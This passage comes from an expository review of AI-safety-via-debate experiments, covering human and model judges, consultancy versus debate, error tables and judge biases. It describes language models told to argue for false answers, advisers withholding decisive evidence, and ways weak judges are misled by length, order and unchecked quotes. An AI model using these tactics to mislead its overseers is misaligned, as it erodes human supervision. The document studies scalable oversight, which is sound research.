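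The two judges were probably better than average. They were right in all 36 of their debates, while the other judges were right in about 80% of the remaining 118. A judge with an 84% chance of being right each time would get 36 debates in a row right about once in 500 attempts. But Michael and colleagues identified the pair afterwards as the best among up to 19 judges, which makes a lucky run much more likely than that. Even ignoring this selection, the pair's record is consistent with a true accuracy of about 92%. If faulty questions limit accuracy to 92.5%, an ideal judge would get all 36 right only about 6% of the time, so the pair may have been lucky or good at guessing what the question writers meant. They also knew the protocol unusually well, and the experiment did not test whether training could bring other judges to their level.

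The judges' care is also hard to separate from how the team collected the data. Human debates began in February, but consultancy was ready only in June and the GPT-4 debaters only in July. Participants came and went as their availability changed. When regular feedback sessions started, they had plenty of practice with human debates but were still learning consultancy. Inexperienced judges would have made consultancy look worse, but inexperienced advisers arguing for the wrong answer would have made it look better.

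Michael and colleagues checked part of this with a statistical model that allows for differences in skill between judges. Human debate still did better than human consultancy (p = 0.0487). The model does not account for how much practice each judge had by a given session, so experience may have contributed to the gap. I think the evidence from missing quotes is stronger than the overall accuracy comparison, because the mechanism is clear and the error table shows a large difference. The claim that careful judges would eliminate most of the other errors is plausible but largely untested.

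Some debates may also have been easy to judge because the debater arguing for the wrong answer was weak. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that these debaters may have missed strong strategies or given up too soon. In one of the five human debates they sampled at random, the incorrect debater used the last speech only to ask for the judge's vote because it would make the debater happy. The judge put 99% on the correct answer, but that is weak evidence of how the same judge would do against a determined liar.

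In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael presented the result as evidence for using debate on hard tasks once models argue well enough, but noted that it came from only one domain. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes the New York University group's attempt in a different domain, in which people who could not program judged the output of short pieces of code. The group ran two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies. Judges were right in 80% of the debates in both pilots, and in 100% of the consultancies in the first pilot and 90% in the second. The group dropped the project because the models argued too poorly for wrong answers and, on harder questions, made too many mistakes on both sides. It did not count the pilots as evidence against debate, since the consultants had rarely deceived the judges.

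## Language models debating before human judges, 2024

In the New York University sessions, GPT-4 argued so poorly for wrong answers that the results could not show how judges cope when a model lies well. Khan and colleagues built stronger debaters from GPT-4-Turbo, a newer OpenAI model, and tested them with human judges between November 2023 and January 2024. Their findings are about the models of that time.

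Before each speech, the model wrote 16 candidate arguments. A second copy of the model, which like the judge had not read the story, estimated how likely each candidate was to win the vote against a bare denial from the other side. The debater used only the highest-rated candidate. Debaters were prompted to make their case in the first round, attack the opponent's case in the second and answer criticism in the third.

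Models trained to be honest often concede when a prompt asks them to defend a falsehood. A concession gives the judge the right answer, so it raises accuracy without showing that debate works. The team repeatedly rewrote its prompts to make concessions rarer, gave both sides the same instructions, and chose wrong answers that had some support in the story. It still listed the debaters' tendency to be honest as a limitation, since debate might work less well with a deceptive model.

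The quote-checking software ignores punctuation and capital letters. The judge's screen shows verified quotes in green and unverified ones in yellow, but a green quote may still come from a different speaker or scene than the debater claims.

### The judges and the test

The team hired 30 fluent English speakers through Pareto, a company that supplies annotators, and paid them $35 an hour. In the first week, the workers judged 24 easy questions and saw the right answer after each one. In the second week, they judged 24 hard questions without feedback. The team then dropped the quarter of workers who agreed least with the others, along with everyone whose written explanations it rated as poor, which left 21 judges. It did not select on accuracy because a real supervisor would have no answer key, but it checked afterwards that ranking the workers by accuracy gave much the same order.

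The results therefore come from judges who had been screened and had practised. The same people judged debates and consultancies, so the screening does not obviously favour either format. An unscreened group would probably have scored lower on both.

In the test, each judge answered up to 47 questions over four weeks. Each question was presented as a finished debate, a live debate, a finished consultancy or a live consultancy. In finished consultancies, GPT-4-Turbo had already questioned the adviser in the judge's place. Debaters could write up to 150 words per speech and advisers up to 300, so neither protocol gave the judge more to read. The software generated a new transcript for every judge, so two people with the same question and format read different arguments.

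### Accuracy with and without questions from the judge

In the 953 test judgements, judges were right 88% of the time in debate and 78% in consultancy. Judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Michael and colleagues found the same ten-point difference between debate and consultancy with human debaters. The difference also persisted in the smaller trials before the test, which used other prompts, word limits and versions of GPT-4. Accuracy in finished debates ranged from 86% to 92% across all these experiments.

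The 60% baseline is less secure because it comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, which may have been easier or harder to guess. The upper limit is also uncertain. Careful readers match the official answer on 89% of QuALITY's HARD questions, but Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every careful reader had answered correctly, so they expected a higher limit for their set. If the limit is 100%, debate closes 70% of the gap between guessing and reading the story (28 of 40 points), and consultancy closes 45%.

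Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy, which surprised the team. Questions should let a judge steer the debate towards whatever is still in doubt. One likely reason is that the judge has not read the story and cannot name the passage that would settle it. Another is that every debate ran for three rounds, so judges could not end one too early, as judges at New York University sometimes did when they controlled the length. None of the 16 judges who answered a survey said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% would have liked more than three rounds.

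Judges in these debates tended to be underconfident, whereas the New York University judges had been overconfident when they reported more than 90% confidence. This may be partly because the interface did not accept a confidence above 95%. Early in training, many judges misunderstood a score meant to reward honest confidence reports and concluded that they should always report the maximum. The team replaced the score with a calibration game that everyone practised on.

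The judges' stated confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy. In finished debates, they were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. If overall accuracy was 88%, about 77% of the less confident verdicts were correct.

### What caused the 161 wrong verdicts

Judges chose the wrong answer 161 times, in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. The team's published percentages for each cause are consistent with 57 of these errors occurring in debates and 104 in consultancies. In the table, "n/a" marks a cause that the team did not apply to that protocol.

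| What went wrong | Share of wrong consultancies | Share of wrong debates | Per 100 consultancies | Per 100 debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from an incorrect adviser | 74% | n/a | 16.3 | n/a |
| Judge trusted an incorrect adviser who had no plausible evidence | 14% | n/a | 3.1 | n/a |
| Judge misread the transcript or missed key evidence | 11% | 25% | 2.4 | 3.0 |
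| Judge reasoned badly | 4% | 2% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Judge relied on a false intuition | 3% | 5% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Judge selected the wrong answer by accident | 3% | 4% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Correct side chose poor quotes | 13% | 67% | 2.9 | 8.0 |
| Correct debater did not answer the opponent | n/a | 26% | n/a | 3.1 |
| Correct side ignored the judge's question | 3% | 5% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Correct side used unverified quotes | 3% | 0% | 0.7 | 0 |
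| Session was hard to follow | 1% | 9% | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Correct answer was hard to show with quotes | 5% | 26% | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Correct answer was only implicit in the story | 4% | 14% | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| All wrong verdicts | | | 22 | 12 |

Withheld evidence was by far the largest problem in consultancy. It led judges to accept the wrong answer in roughly a third of the sessions where the adviser argued for it.

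One of these sessions used a story in which a woman named Matilda looks for Haron Gorka, whom nobody in the town of Cedar Falls knows. The judge had to decide whether Gorka was an interstellar visitor or someone using a false name. The adviser argued for the false name and quoted townspeople who had never heard of him. The judge sensibly asked whether Gorka might be a space traveller with an alias, and later whether he might be a recluse. The adviser responded with more quotations from baffled townspeople and left out a line about centuries of travel between star systems. The judge wrongly chose the false name with 55% confidence, writing that there did not seem to be evidence of a visitor from space.

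Questioning worked better in a session about why a man called Conners was upset with a colleague. The adviser arguing for the wrong answer said that a senator had "chewed out" Conners. The judge asked for a passage that mentioned a senator, and then for one that showed the confrontation. The adviser could produce only a remark about a senator's secretary and admitted that the rest was inference, so the judge put 85% on the correct answer. The wrong answer depended on a particular event, so the adviser's failure to quote it counted against that answer. In the Gorka session, the missing passage supported the answer the adviser was arguing against, and the judge had no way to know that it existed.

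The first row of the table applies only to consultancy, because in debate the opponent can supply such passages. As in the earlier experiment, part of the difference comes from how errors are labelled. Counting errors from withheld evidence together with those from the correct side's poor quotes gives about 19 per 100 consultancies and 8 per 100 debates. The New York University figures were about 19 and 7, so the pattern held with models instead of human debaters and with a new group of judges.

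The table leaves out some undue trust in debates because it applies that label only to trust in a lone adviser. A judge who takes an incorrect debater's word is counted in another row. This mistake occurs in one of the published debates, which asked what a character called Paul is doing in Tangier. Paul and the narrator are both aliens, but Paul is looking for meat, while the narrator is scouting for thrill-seeking tourists. The incorrect debater quoted the narrator's explanation and attributed it to Paul. The correct debater objected but offered only Paul's own line about protein, repeating it in all three rounds. The judge complained that no quote showed who was speaking, but leaned towards the incorrect debater because the words were highlighted as genuine, and wrote, "I trust their word in that quote really being Paul."

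The correct debater could have settled who was speaking by starting the quote one sentence earlier, where the narrator asks the question and Paul replies. The team reasonably classified the debate as a case of poor quote selection, but the judge also assumed that a check on the quote's wording confirmed who said it.

Poor quotes from the correct side cause 67% of the wrong judgments in debate. They look like a much rarer cause in consultancy, partly because half of the consultancies have no correct side. When the adviser is correct, poor quotes cause about 6 wrong judgments per 100 consultancies, compared with 8 per 100 debates. Most of the apparent increase in debate therefore comes from having a correct debater in every session. The rest may be due to the opponent, who can exploit a weak case.

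Inattention occurred at nearly the same rate in both protocols, as it did at New York University, here between 2 and 3 times per 100 sessions. At most 20 of the 57 wrong debates involved a judging mistake. In the other 37 or more, the team blamed the debater or the question. Perfectly attentive judges would still have been wrong in about 8 of every 100 debates, unless they could have made up for the missing quotes. These results give less reason to expect gains from training judges than Michael and colleagues found in their own errors. They give more reason to expect gains from better debaters, since a model that searched the story more thoroughly would find more of the decisive passages. But a better search would also help the incorrect side, so the gain depends on how much more the correct side has to find.

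### How much judges depend on quotes

In the survey, taken before the final test, 13 of the 16 judges who replied (81%) said they mostly relied on quotes to decide. This was reasonable, since they had no other hard evidence. Model judges needed more explicit instructions before they discounted unverified quotes at all.

The habit is a problem when the right answer is hard to quote. A question may depend on a character's motives, or on something that never happens in the story, so that no single passage proves the answer. The team found that the correct answer was hard to show with quotes in 26% of the debates that judges got wrong, and only implicit in 14%. Together, these account for up to 5 errors per 100 debates, or fewer if the labels overlap. A short word limit makes the problem worse because a debater can't reproduce a whole scene.

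Khan and colleagues tested the value of quotes by removing parts of the transcript, with GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge. The debaters could present only quotes, only arguments, or both. Accuracy was highest with quotes alone and lowest with arguments alone, in consultancy as well as debate. The incorrect side could make things up when there were no quotes, but with quotes alone it had to persuade the judge using real sentences from a story that supported the other answer, without being able to explain them away. The team still kept both quotes and arguments in its main experiments because a bare list of quotes is unnatural for a person to read.

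This agrees with the reading experiments by Parrish and colleagues, in which quotes helped human judges and adding arguments slightly lowered their accuracy. But those judges could search the story themselves, and the later test used a model judge, so neither result proves that people who cannot see the story would do best with quotes alone. There is some reason to think human judges would reach verdicts similar to the model's. In an online discussion of the results, the team said it had also given GPT-4 the human debates from New York University, and that the model agreed with the human judges much more often in debate than in consultancy.

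### Overreliance, or dependence on what debaters select

The term "overreliance on quotes" suggests that judges would do better by giving quotes less weight and arguments more. The experiment with the model judge suggests the opposite, because that judge became more accurate when the arguments were removed. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports a loosely similar result for human judges. People judged debates about mystery stories, and those who based their verdict on physical evidence tended to be right more often. The pattern is less clear once the difficulty of the stories is considered. In an easier story, judges who cited physical evidence were right 63% of the time, while the others were right 76% of the time. No kind of reasoning protected judges from the deliberate manipulation in those debates.

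The phrase fits the Tangier judge, who inferred more from a highlighted quote than the software had checked, and a judge who rejects a true answer only because nobody can quote it. But in far more of the debates that judges got wrong, the problem was that the correct side chose its quotes poorly, rather than either kind of difficult answer. The story usually contained a better quote in those debates, and judges would not have seen it even if they had given less weight to the quotes they were shown.

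It is therefore more accurate to say that judges depend on what the debaters select. When both debaters select well, each can use quotes to correct the other. In one debate, the judge had to decide what a girl called Teena did on a hike with her friend Eddie. The debater arguing for the wrong answer claimed that Eddie taught her about isotopes on the way and quoted his explanation at length. The quote was genuine, but Eddie gave the explanation later, at dinner. The other debater quoted Teena's mother asking him to explain radioisotopes, which showed that the lesson came after the hike, and the judge put 85% on the correct answer. If a single adviser had presented the same misleading quote, no one would have corrected it.

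Letting a neutral reader choose the quotes, or showing the judge a few lines of the story around each one, could separate the two explanations directly. If judges go wrong mainly because the quotes are poorly chosen, their accuracy should rise. If they mainly read too much into quotes, better quotes should help much less, although the extra lines might still correct a mistake about the speaker. Khan and colleagues ran neither test, but they found that combining several judges' verdicts on a question raised debate accuracy to 95–98%. Each judge had read a different transcript, so combining verdicts may have compensated for poorly chosen quotes in one transcript as well as for individual judges' mistakes.

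The reliance on quotes also limits where these results apply. Khan and colleagues warned that, without verified evidence, an incorrect debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is true. Ryan, a commenter in the same online discussion, objected that debates about a hidden text are a narrow test and that the paper's abstract overstated its results. The team agreed that debate needed testing in other domains. In the team's earlier trials without hidden text, GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself, and on nine of ten sets of questions this did worse than having a model answer without a debate. Kenton et al. (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, likewise found that debate beat direct answering when only the debaters could read the source, but results on other tasks were mixed. Tasks without a hidden text remove both the quotes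 and the judge's ignorance of the source, so these comparisons do not show which matters more.

Judges may rely on what the debaters chose to show them even when they could look further. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined model judges that had the full statement of a programming problem and could trace a proposed solution on inputs they chose. When these judges accepted a wrong program, they had traced only the test cases the debaters put in the transcript 35% to 70% of the time, depending on the models involved.

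## Language models as judges: length, order, confidence and unchecked quotes

Human judges are slow and expensive, so many debate experiments use a language model instead. Khan and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo as a judge alongside their human judges. It was right 76% of the time with debate, 54% with consultancy, 48% when it saw only the question and the two answers, and 92.5% when it could read the whole story. The human judges did better under every protocol.

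The team found four biases in its model judges that may explain part of the shortfall. The judges favoured longer arguments, changed some verdicts when the order of the answers changed, were overconfident, and gave weight to quotes that the software had marked as unverified. These measurements date from the winter of 2023–24 and are not estimates for 2026 models, but they still matter because later debate experiments adopted some of the same precautions.

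### Longer arguments

The team ran into the problem while testing a method in which a model criticises a debater's draft and the debater rewrites it. The rewritten arguments won more votes but were also much longer, so the team could not tell whether they were any better.

To find out, the team held a tournament on 291 questions with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The six debaters were versions of GPT-4-Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 2.1, told to write 100, 200 or 300 words. The team scored them with Elo ratings, a chess system that turns wins and losses into points. A debater rated 100 points above its opponent should win about 64% of the votes. Ratings rose noticeably with the word count.

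Khan and colleagues concluded that the judge preferred long arguments to shorter, more truthful ones. The tournament alone does not establish this, because a 300-word argument has room for more evidence, and more evidence should sway an unbiased judge too. A cleaner test would pad an argument with words that add no information.

They addressed this with a word limit, asking debaters for 100 words and discarding arguments shorter than 70 or longer than 150. The software generated three candidates for each argument, and if too few passed, it shortened the overlong ones to fit. This removes most of what a debater can gain by writing more than its opponent. A 150-word argument can still face one of 70 words, but GPT-4-Turbo usually stayed close to the target.

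Length can still affect the judge's decision when both debaters have the same word limit. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) tested five small open models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One copy of a model explained the true answer, another defended a false one, and a third judged after a single speech from each. The researchers raised the limit for both debaters from 30 to 300 words in steps of 30.

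Most of the models made the fewest confident mistakes when the word limit was around 90 to 120. Above that range, Mistral 7B made more confident mistakes again as the limit rose, while Phi-4 14B continued to make comparatively few. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that very short answers give the judge too little to work with and that very long ones overwhelm it with rhetoric, but they did not test this explanation. Whatever the cause, the choice of word limit may affect the judge's error rate, even if both debaters obey the limit.

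### Labels and the order of the answers

Khan and colleagues handled position bias by swapping answers A and B, along with their arguments, and counting both verdicts. The debaters' instructions never mentioned the letters or the opponent's name, so the software could swap the answers without leaving stray references in the text. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker OpenAI model, had the largest bias. The team also considered GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that turns a model into an assistant, because its confidence should have been better calibrated, but it chose answer A every time.

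Khan and colleagues are inconsistent about how position bias in people compares with that in models. In the text, they say that human judges and GPT-4-Turbo had similar position bias, and that the bias was larger in people who saw no debate. In the caption to the figure with these results, they call the human bias minimal, in contrast to that of model judges. Both descriptions could be roughly right if GPT-4-Turbo's bias was small and the caption refers mainly to weaker models. The estimate for people is also less precise, because the test had just 47 questions and no person judged the same debate in both orders, so the team could only compare different debates.

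Swapping the sides changes the label on each answer, its place on the page, and whose speech appears first in each round. Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, varied some of these separately. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 name the winners of written debates between users of debate.org, where a Pro side supports a claim and a Con side opposes it. The website's audience had voted on which side argued more convincingly, and Liu and colleagues counted a verdict as correct if it matched the vote, so their accuracy figures measure how often the models agreed with the audience, not how often they found the truth.

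GPT-4 agreed with the audience in 86% of debates and GPT-3.5 in 82%. Two of the researchers judged 75 of the debates themselves and agreed with the audience 77% and 79% of the time. Irrelevant details of the prompt still affected the models' verdicts. The table below shows how many verdicts changed, out of about 1,300 debates, when the team altered the labels or the order in which the prompt named the two sides.

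| Change to the prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange the labels A and B | 178 followed B, 59 followed A | 36 followed B, 4 followed A |
| Exchange the labels 1 and −1 | 556 followed −1, 33 followed 1 | 166 followed −1, 11 followed 1 |
| Always name Pro first, instead of using a random order | 86 moved to the side named second, 25 to the side named first | 54 moved to the side named second, 6 to the side named first |

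In 556 debates, or more than 40% of the total, GPT-3.5 chose whichever side had the label −1. The labels affected GPT-4 much less, but it also favored −1. GPT-3.5 was also sensitive to the wording of the question. When Liu and colleagues asked for the loser instead of the winner, GPT-3.5's agreement with the audience fell to 38%, which is worse than guessing, while GPT-4's was still 81%.

Some of this bias is easy to avoid by choosing neutral labels. GPT-3.5 showed very little preference between the labels M and N, which are adjacent in the alphabet like A and B but do not usually stand for first and second. Neutral labels remove a cause of error, whereas swapping only spreads its effects evenly over both answers.

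A fixed correction for order bias would be risky because the direction of the bias can change. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4 favoured the side named second, while earlier research found that it favoured the first. Researchers would have to measure the bias again for each model and prompt.

### The advantage of speaking last

When debaters take turns, judges may also favor whoever speaks last. In the debate.org collection, the audience chose the last speaker as the winner 68% of the time. To see whether the models had a preference of their own, Liu and colleagues drew a sample in which the audience had chosen the first and last speakers equally often. With the labels A and B, GPT-3.5 chose the last speaker in 64% of these debates and GPT-4 in 55%. If the audience gave the last speaker too much credit, these figures understate the models' bias.

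Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, found the same tendency in a newer judge, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Four stronger models debated 145 questions of morals or opinion, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time and needs to pass. Each debater made three speeches of about 200 words. In the sequential version, the second debater could read the opponent's latest speech before replying.

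Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates, with each model opening half of them. If order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain. The exception was OpenAI's o3 against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. o3 won 76% of those debates, so few of them may have been close enough for speaking order to change the result.

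This speaking-order effect is not necessarily the judge's mistake. The second debater can answer all three of the opponent's speeches and the first can answer only two, so even a fair judge might find the second debater's case stronger. Because the questions had no official answers, Carro and colleagues could not measure how often the advantage produced a wrong verdict.

The speeches in a sequential debate can't be swapped, so Carro and colleagues reversed which model opened and combined the results. This averages out the advantage of speaking second across the two models, but the second speaker in each debate still has it. Having both debaters write simultaneously removes the extra reply, but one speech must still appear above the other on the page, so the team swapped the order of the arguments in its simultaneous debates.

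Debate format may also affect which model looks more persuasive. GPT-4o had an Elo rating of −60 in sequential debates and −35 in simultaneous ones, while Gemini 2.0 Flash had ratings of −54 and −88. The two weakest debaters therefore swapped ranks. The formats also differed in how models came to defend a position, so speaking order may not fully explain the swap.

### Confident mistakes

Khan and colleagues measured a model judge's confidence by giving GPT-4-Turbo the same transcripts their human judges had read, prompting it to reply with only the letter A or B, and recording the probability it gave each letter. The model was overconfident under every protocol, while people judging debates were underconfident. The model was better calibrated in live debates, probably because those transcripts included comments from the human judges, which often hint at the judge's own view.

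The human judges could not report more than 95% confidence, and the model had no such limit, which may explain part of the difference between them. The model's overconfidence was still a problem, especially in consultancy, where even its most confident verdicts were not very accurate. When the team kept only the verdicts above a given level of confidence, debate did better than consultancy at every level.

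Khan and colleagues expected the model to be close to 50% confident whenever swapping the answers changed its verdict. Its confidence was lower on average in these cases, but they report that in 25% of cases the model reversed its decision and remained more than 98% confident. They seem to mean a quarter of the reversals, but could mean a quarter of all debates.

Someone who needs an answer to one question then has two confident, opposite verdicts. Averaging the probabilities would at least reveal the conflict. If the judge gives the first answer 98% in one order and 2% in the other, the average is 50%, which correctly shows that the debate has not settled the question. Averaging would not help when the judge is confidently wrong in both orders. Khan and colleagues offered remedies for the other three biases but not for overconfidence in general.

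Agarwal and Khanna designed a measure that gives more weight to confident mistakes. It is the judge's total confidence in its wrong verdicts divided by its total confidence in all its verdicts. Suppose a judge decides ten debates, three wrongly with a confidence of 0.9 each and seven correctly with a confidence of 0.6 each. Its ordinary error rate is 30%, but its weighted rate is 2.7 divided by 6.9, or 39%. A weighted rate above the ordinary one means the judge is, on average, more confident when it is wrong than when it is right.

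Models in the experiment usually stated less confidence in wrong verdicts than in right ones. Phi-4 14B was an exception, making comparatively few confident mistakes overall but stating nearly as much confidence as usual when it chose the false answer. So even if a judge has a low error rate, its stated confidence may not help users spot the errors that remain.

The cause of the mistakes is less clear. Agarwal and Khanna told the debater with the false answer to be forceful and emotional, and the debater with the true answer to be neutral. They attribute the errors to persuasive style, but they did not swap the styles or give both debaters the same one. They also never had the judge answer without reading any arguments. One question was whether sharks can get cancer. They can, but a model that already believed the popular myth that they can't would have chosen the false answer without any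 persuasion.

### Quotes marked as unverified

Khan and colleagues call the fourth bias sycophancy, meaning that a judge accepts what a debater tells it even after a warning. They tested it by altering the quote labels in finished debates on 150 questions. In some copies they removed all the labels, and in others they marked the genuine quotes of either the correct or the incorrect debater as unverified. The quoted words stayed the same, so any change in the verdicts had to come from the labels.

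With the team's original instructions, the judge was about equally accurate in every version, so the labels had little effect on its verdicts. The team then explained the checking system in more detail and told the judge to consider it while reasoning about the debate. Accuracy was then high when the incorrect debater's quotes were labelled unverified and low when the correct debater's were.

The new instructions worked, but they also made the judge depend on the software that checks quotes. The software requires the words to match, so a correct debater who miscopies one word of a decisive passage will now lose credit for it. Ignoring such a quote might be better than trusting it, since the judge cannot tell a copying mistake from an invented quote, but the judge then gives true evidence too little weight.

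Swapping the answers and limiting their length do not reduce this bias. Deleting unverified quotes before the judge reads the debate would be more direct than asking the judge to discount them. However, a debater could still make the same false claim in its own words, and the judge would see no label marking it as unverified.

### Why more rounds did not help

Extending debates beyond two rounds did not make language model judges more accurate in a test by Khan and colleagues, although extra rounds should give the correct debater more chances to expose a false claim. GPT-4-Turbo debaters argued over 400 questions for up to six rounds. When GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge, accuracy fell significantly after the second round. GPT-4-Turbo remained accurate as a judge but did not improve, and the best results came after one or two rounds. The team still used three rounds in its main experiments so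 that debaters could criticise each other and respond.

The team offers two explanations. One is that weaker models cannot keep track of a long exchange and weigh its parts. The other is that the incorrect debater becomes more persuasive over time, because the correct debater often fails to find the best quotes and so gains little from the extra rounds.

Another of the team's measurements counts against the second explanation, at least for the stronger judge. GPT-4-Turbo estimated how likely each candidate speech was to win, and in later rounds its estimates fell for the incorrect debater and rose for the correct one. This evidence is limited because the model compared each speech with a bare denial instead of a real reply. But it fits the finding that GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy held up while GPT-3.5-Turbo's declined, which suggests that the main cause was the weaker judge's trouble with long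 exchanges.

Length may matter more than the number of replies. Each round adds about 200 words, so even with a limit on each speech, a six-round debate contains roughly 1,200 words, compared with 200 for a single round. Varying the number of rounds while keeping the total length constant would show whether the judge struggles with the back-and-forth or with the amount of text.

In consultancy, accuracy instead rose as the rounds continued. Incorrect advisers became less persuasive, and the team suspects that asking questions made the model judge less deferential. Asking questions did not have the same benefit in debate. Model judges were less accurate with live debates than with finished ones, whereas people did equally well with both. In a debate, an opponent already challenges each claim, so the judge's own questions may add less than they do in consultancy.

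### What swapping and word limits leave in place

Swapping evens out the effects of labels and layout, and word limits remove most of the advantage of writing more. Neither affects a judge's preference for one side of the question. Liu and colleagues randomised the labels and the order in which the prompt named the sides, and used their balanced sample to control for who spoke last. GPT-3.5 still leaned towards the Pro side, while GPT-4 leaned towards Con.

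In simultaneous debates, the judge in the experiments by Carro and colleagues also gave the same answer to a question in about 85% of trials on average, even though the debaters and the order of their arguments varied. The team suspects that the judge's prior beliefs had a large influence. But some questions were lopsided, such as whether a judge in court should take a bribe to let a defendant go. Consistent verdicts on such a question may only mean that one side had much better arguments.

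Asking a model to explain its reasoning before it gives a verdict may not reduce bias, even when it appears to. When Liu and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 in a small pilot, the model's preference for the side named second, which was always Con, seemed to disappear. But the model then favoured Pro more than it did when the team randomised the order. The researchers think the explanations more likely introduced a new bias in the opposite direction than removed the old one. If so, the two biases may not cancel out under a different prompt.

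Taking several verdicts from the same judge has a similar limitation. When Khan and colleagues took the majority of three GPT-4-Turbo verdicts on each debate, accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, and further votes added nothing. Voting reduces mistakes that vary between attempts but can't correct a preference that affects every attempt. This may be why it slightly lowered accuracy in consultancy, where the judge often trusted the adviser too much.

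Showing the judge worked examples helped somewhat more. Four past debates with their correct answers raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by 6 points but did not help GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-3.5-Turbo did improve when the team trained it on the correct answers to 569 examples from the New York University debates, but training it to imitate the human judges' written reasoning made it worse. Both methods require debates with known answers, which a supervisor will not have for the hardest questions. The judge would have to learn from easier questions and may still fail on harder ones.

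## Whether more skilled debaters make judges more accurate

In the 2024 test with human judges, poor quotes from the correct debater contributed to most of the wrong debate verdicts. Training debaters to choose better quotes would also help the incorrect side, because both debaters are copies of one model. Four teams studied whether judges become more accurate when debaters are more skilled, and their results, from 2023 and 2024, range from a clear gain to no visible effect.

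### Measuring skill without an answer key

Khan and colleagues measured a debater's skill by how often the judge chose its answer, because a supervisor can count the judge's choices even without being able to check the answers. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so each pair of debaters argued every question twice, switching sides the second time, and the team averaged the two win rates.

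The team built 20 debaters from GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and two versions of Claude. It varied their skill mainly through best-of-N sampling, which picks the best of N drafts of a speech, with N ranging from 1 to 32. The human test used the same method with 16 drafts per speech. Some debaters also rewrote their drafts after criticism, but this helped less than choosing among more drafts.

Each debater met four opponents of similar standing on 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The team converted the win rates into Elo ratings, using this formula for the chance that one debater beats another:

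probability of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap / 400))

The gap is the debater's rating minus its opponent's. When each model chose from 16 drafts, GPT-4-Turbo had a rating of 141 and GPT-3.5-Turbo had a rating of −60. The gap is 201 points, so the exponent is about −0.50, and 10 to that power is about 0.31. Dividing 1 by 1.31 gives GPT-4-Turbo a 76% chance of winning.

These two ratings combine the verdicts of three model judges, some of which favored the better debater more often than others. When GPT-4-Turbo with 32 drafts debated GPT-3.5-Turbo with 8, it won 82% of the votes from a GPT-4-Turbo judge, 75% from Claude 2.1 and 70% from GPT-3.5-Turbo.

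This kind of Elo rating contains no information about which answers are correct. To connect skill with judge accuracy, Khan and colleagues used the official answers to give each debater two more ratings, one for defending correct answers and one for defending incorrect ones. When a model debates a copy of itself, the gap between these two ratings predicts how often the correct side wins, which is the judge's accuracy.

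More skilled debaters make the judge more accurate only when the added skill helps the correct side more than the incorrect side. Suppose a model has a rating of 100 when it argues for correct answers and 0 when it argues for incorrect ones. The formula predicts an accuracy of 64%. If training adds 200 points to both ratings, the model will beat its old rivals more often, but accuracy will stay at 64%. If training adds 200 points to the first rating and 100 to the second, accuracy will rise to 76%.

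### Accuracy rose in debate and fell in consultancy

In the tournament, debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. The team then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 other questions, and judge accuracy rose with the debater's rating.

Accuracy also rose with debater skill when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the debates. This is useful evidence because GPT-4-Turbo had selected the drafts, and debaters tuned to one judge's weaknesses might not have helped another. In a related test, GPT-4-Base selected the drafts and GPT-4-Turbo judged. Accuracy was lower and rose less clearly with skill. If selecting drafts for a particular judge mainly exploited that judge, the mismatch should have raised accuracy. But GPT-4-Base was also a poor selector, with a strong bias towards answer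 A, so the test can't separate the effect of the mismatch from the effect of poor selection.

The choice of model affected a debater's rating more than the number of drafts did, and the benefit of extra drafts levelled off after 16. Much of the trend therefore comes from comparing weak models with strong ones. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael describe the relationship between debater skill and judge accuracy as ambiguous among GPT-4-level debaters, which matter most for predicting what stronger models would do.

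In consultancy, by contrast, the judge became less accurate as advisers became more persuasive, because advisers with wrong answers improved more than advisers with right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models already argued well for correct answers, and that selecting among drafts gave them a chance to find deceptive arguments.

Part of this decline follows from how researchers score consultancy. Advisers are right half of the time, so a judge that sides with the adviser in 90% of sessions must accept at least 80% of the wrong answers, and its accuracy can't exceed 60%. Debate has no such limit, because the judge always has to reject one of the two debaters. According to Arnesen and colleagues, the judge in this experiment agreed with the strongest advisers more than 90% of the time, so the decline reflects an unusually deferential judge as well as skilled advisers.

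To see whether the result held for people, Khan and colleagues collected 519 human judgements of two lower-rated models, Claude 2.1 with four drafts (rated 79) and GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 drafts (rated −60). People were less accurate when judging these models' debates than in any of the team's experiments with GPT-4 debaters. Both models were also much less persuasive as advisers.

However, people were about equally accurate with the two weaker models, even though their ratings were 139 points apart. Accuracy differed much more between Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo, which were only 62 points apart. The ratings came from model judges, and people seem to find different arguments persuasive than models do. The questions also differed between experiments. The human results therefore suggest that people judge more accurately with GPT-4-Turbo than with weaker debaters, but they don't show that each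 increase in rating makes people more accurate.

### Two tests with weaker effects

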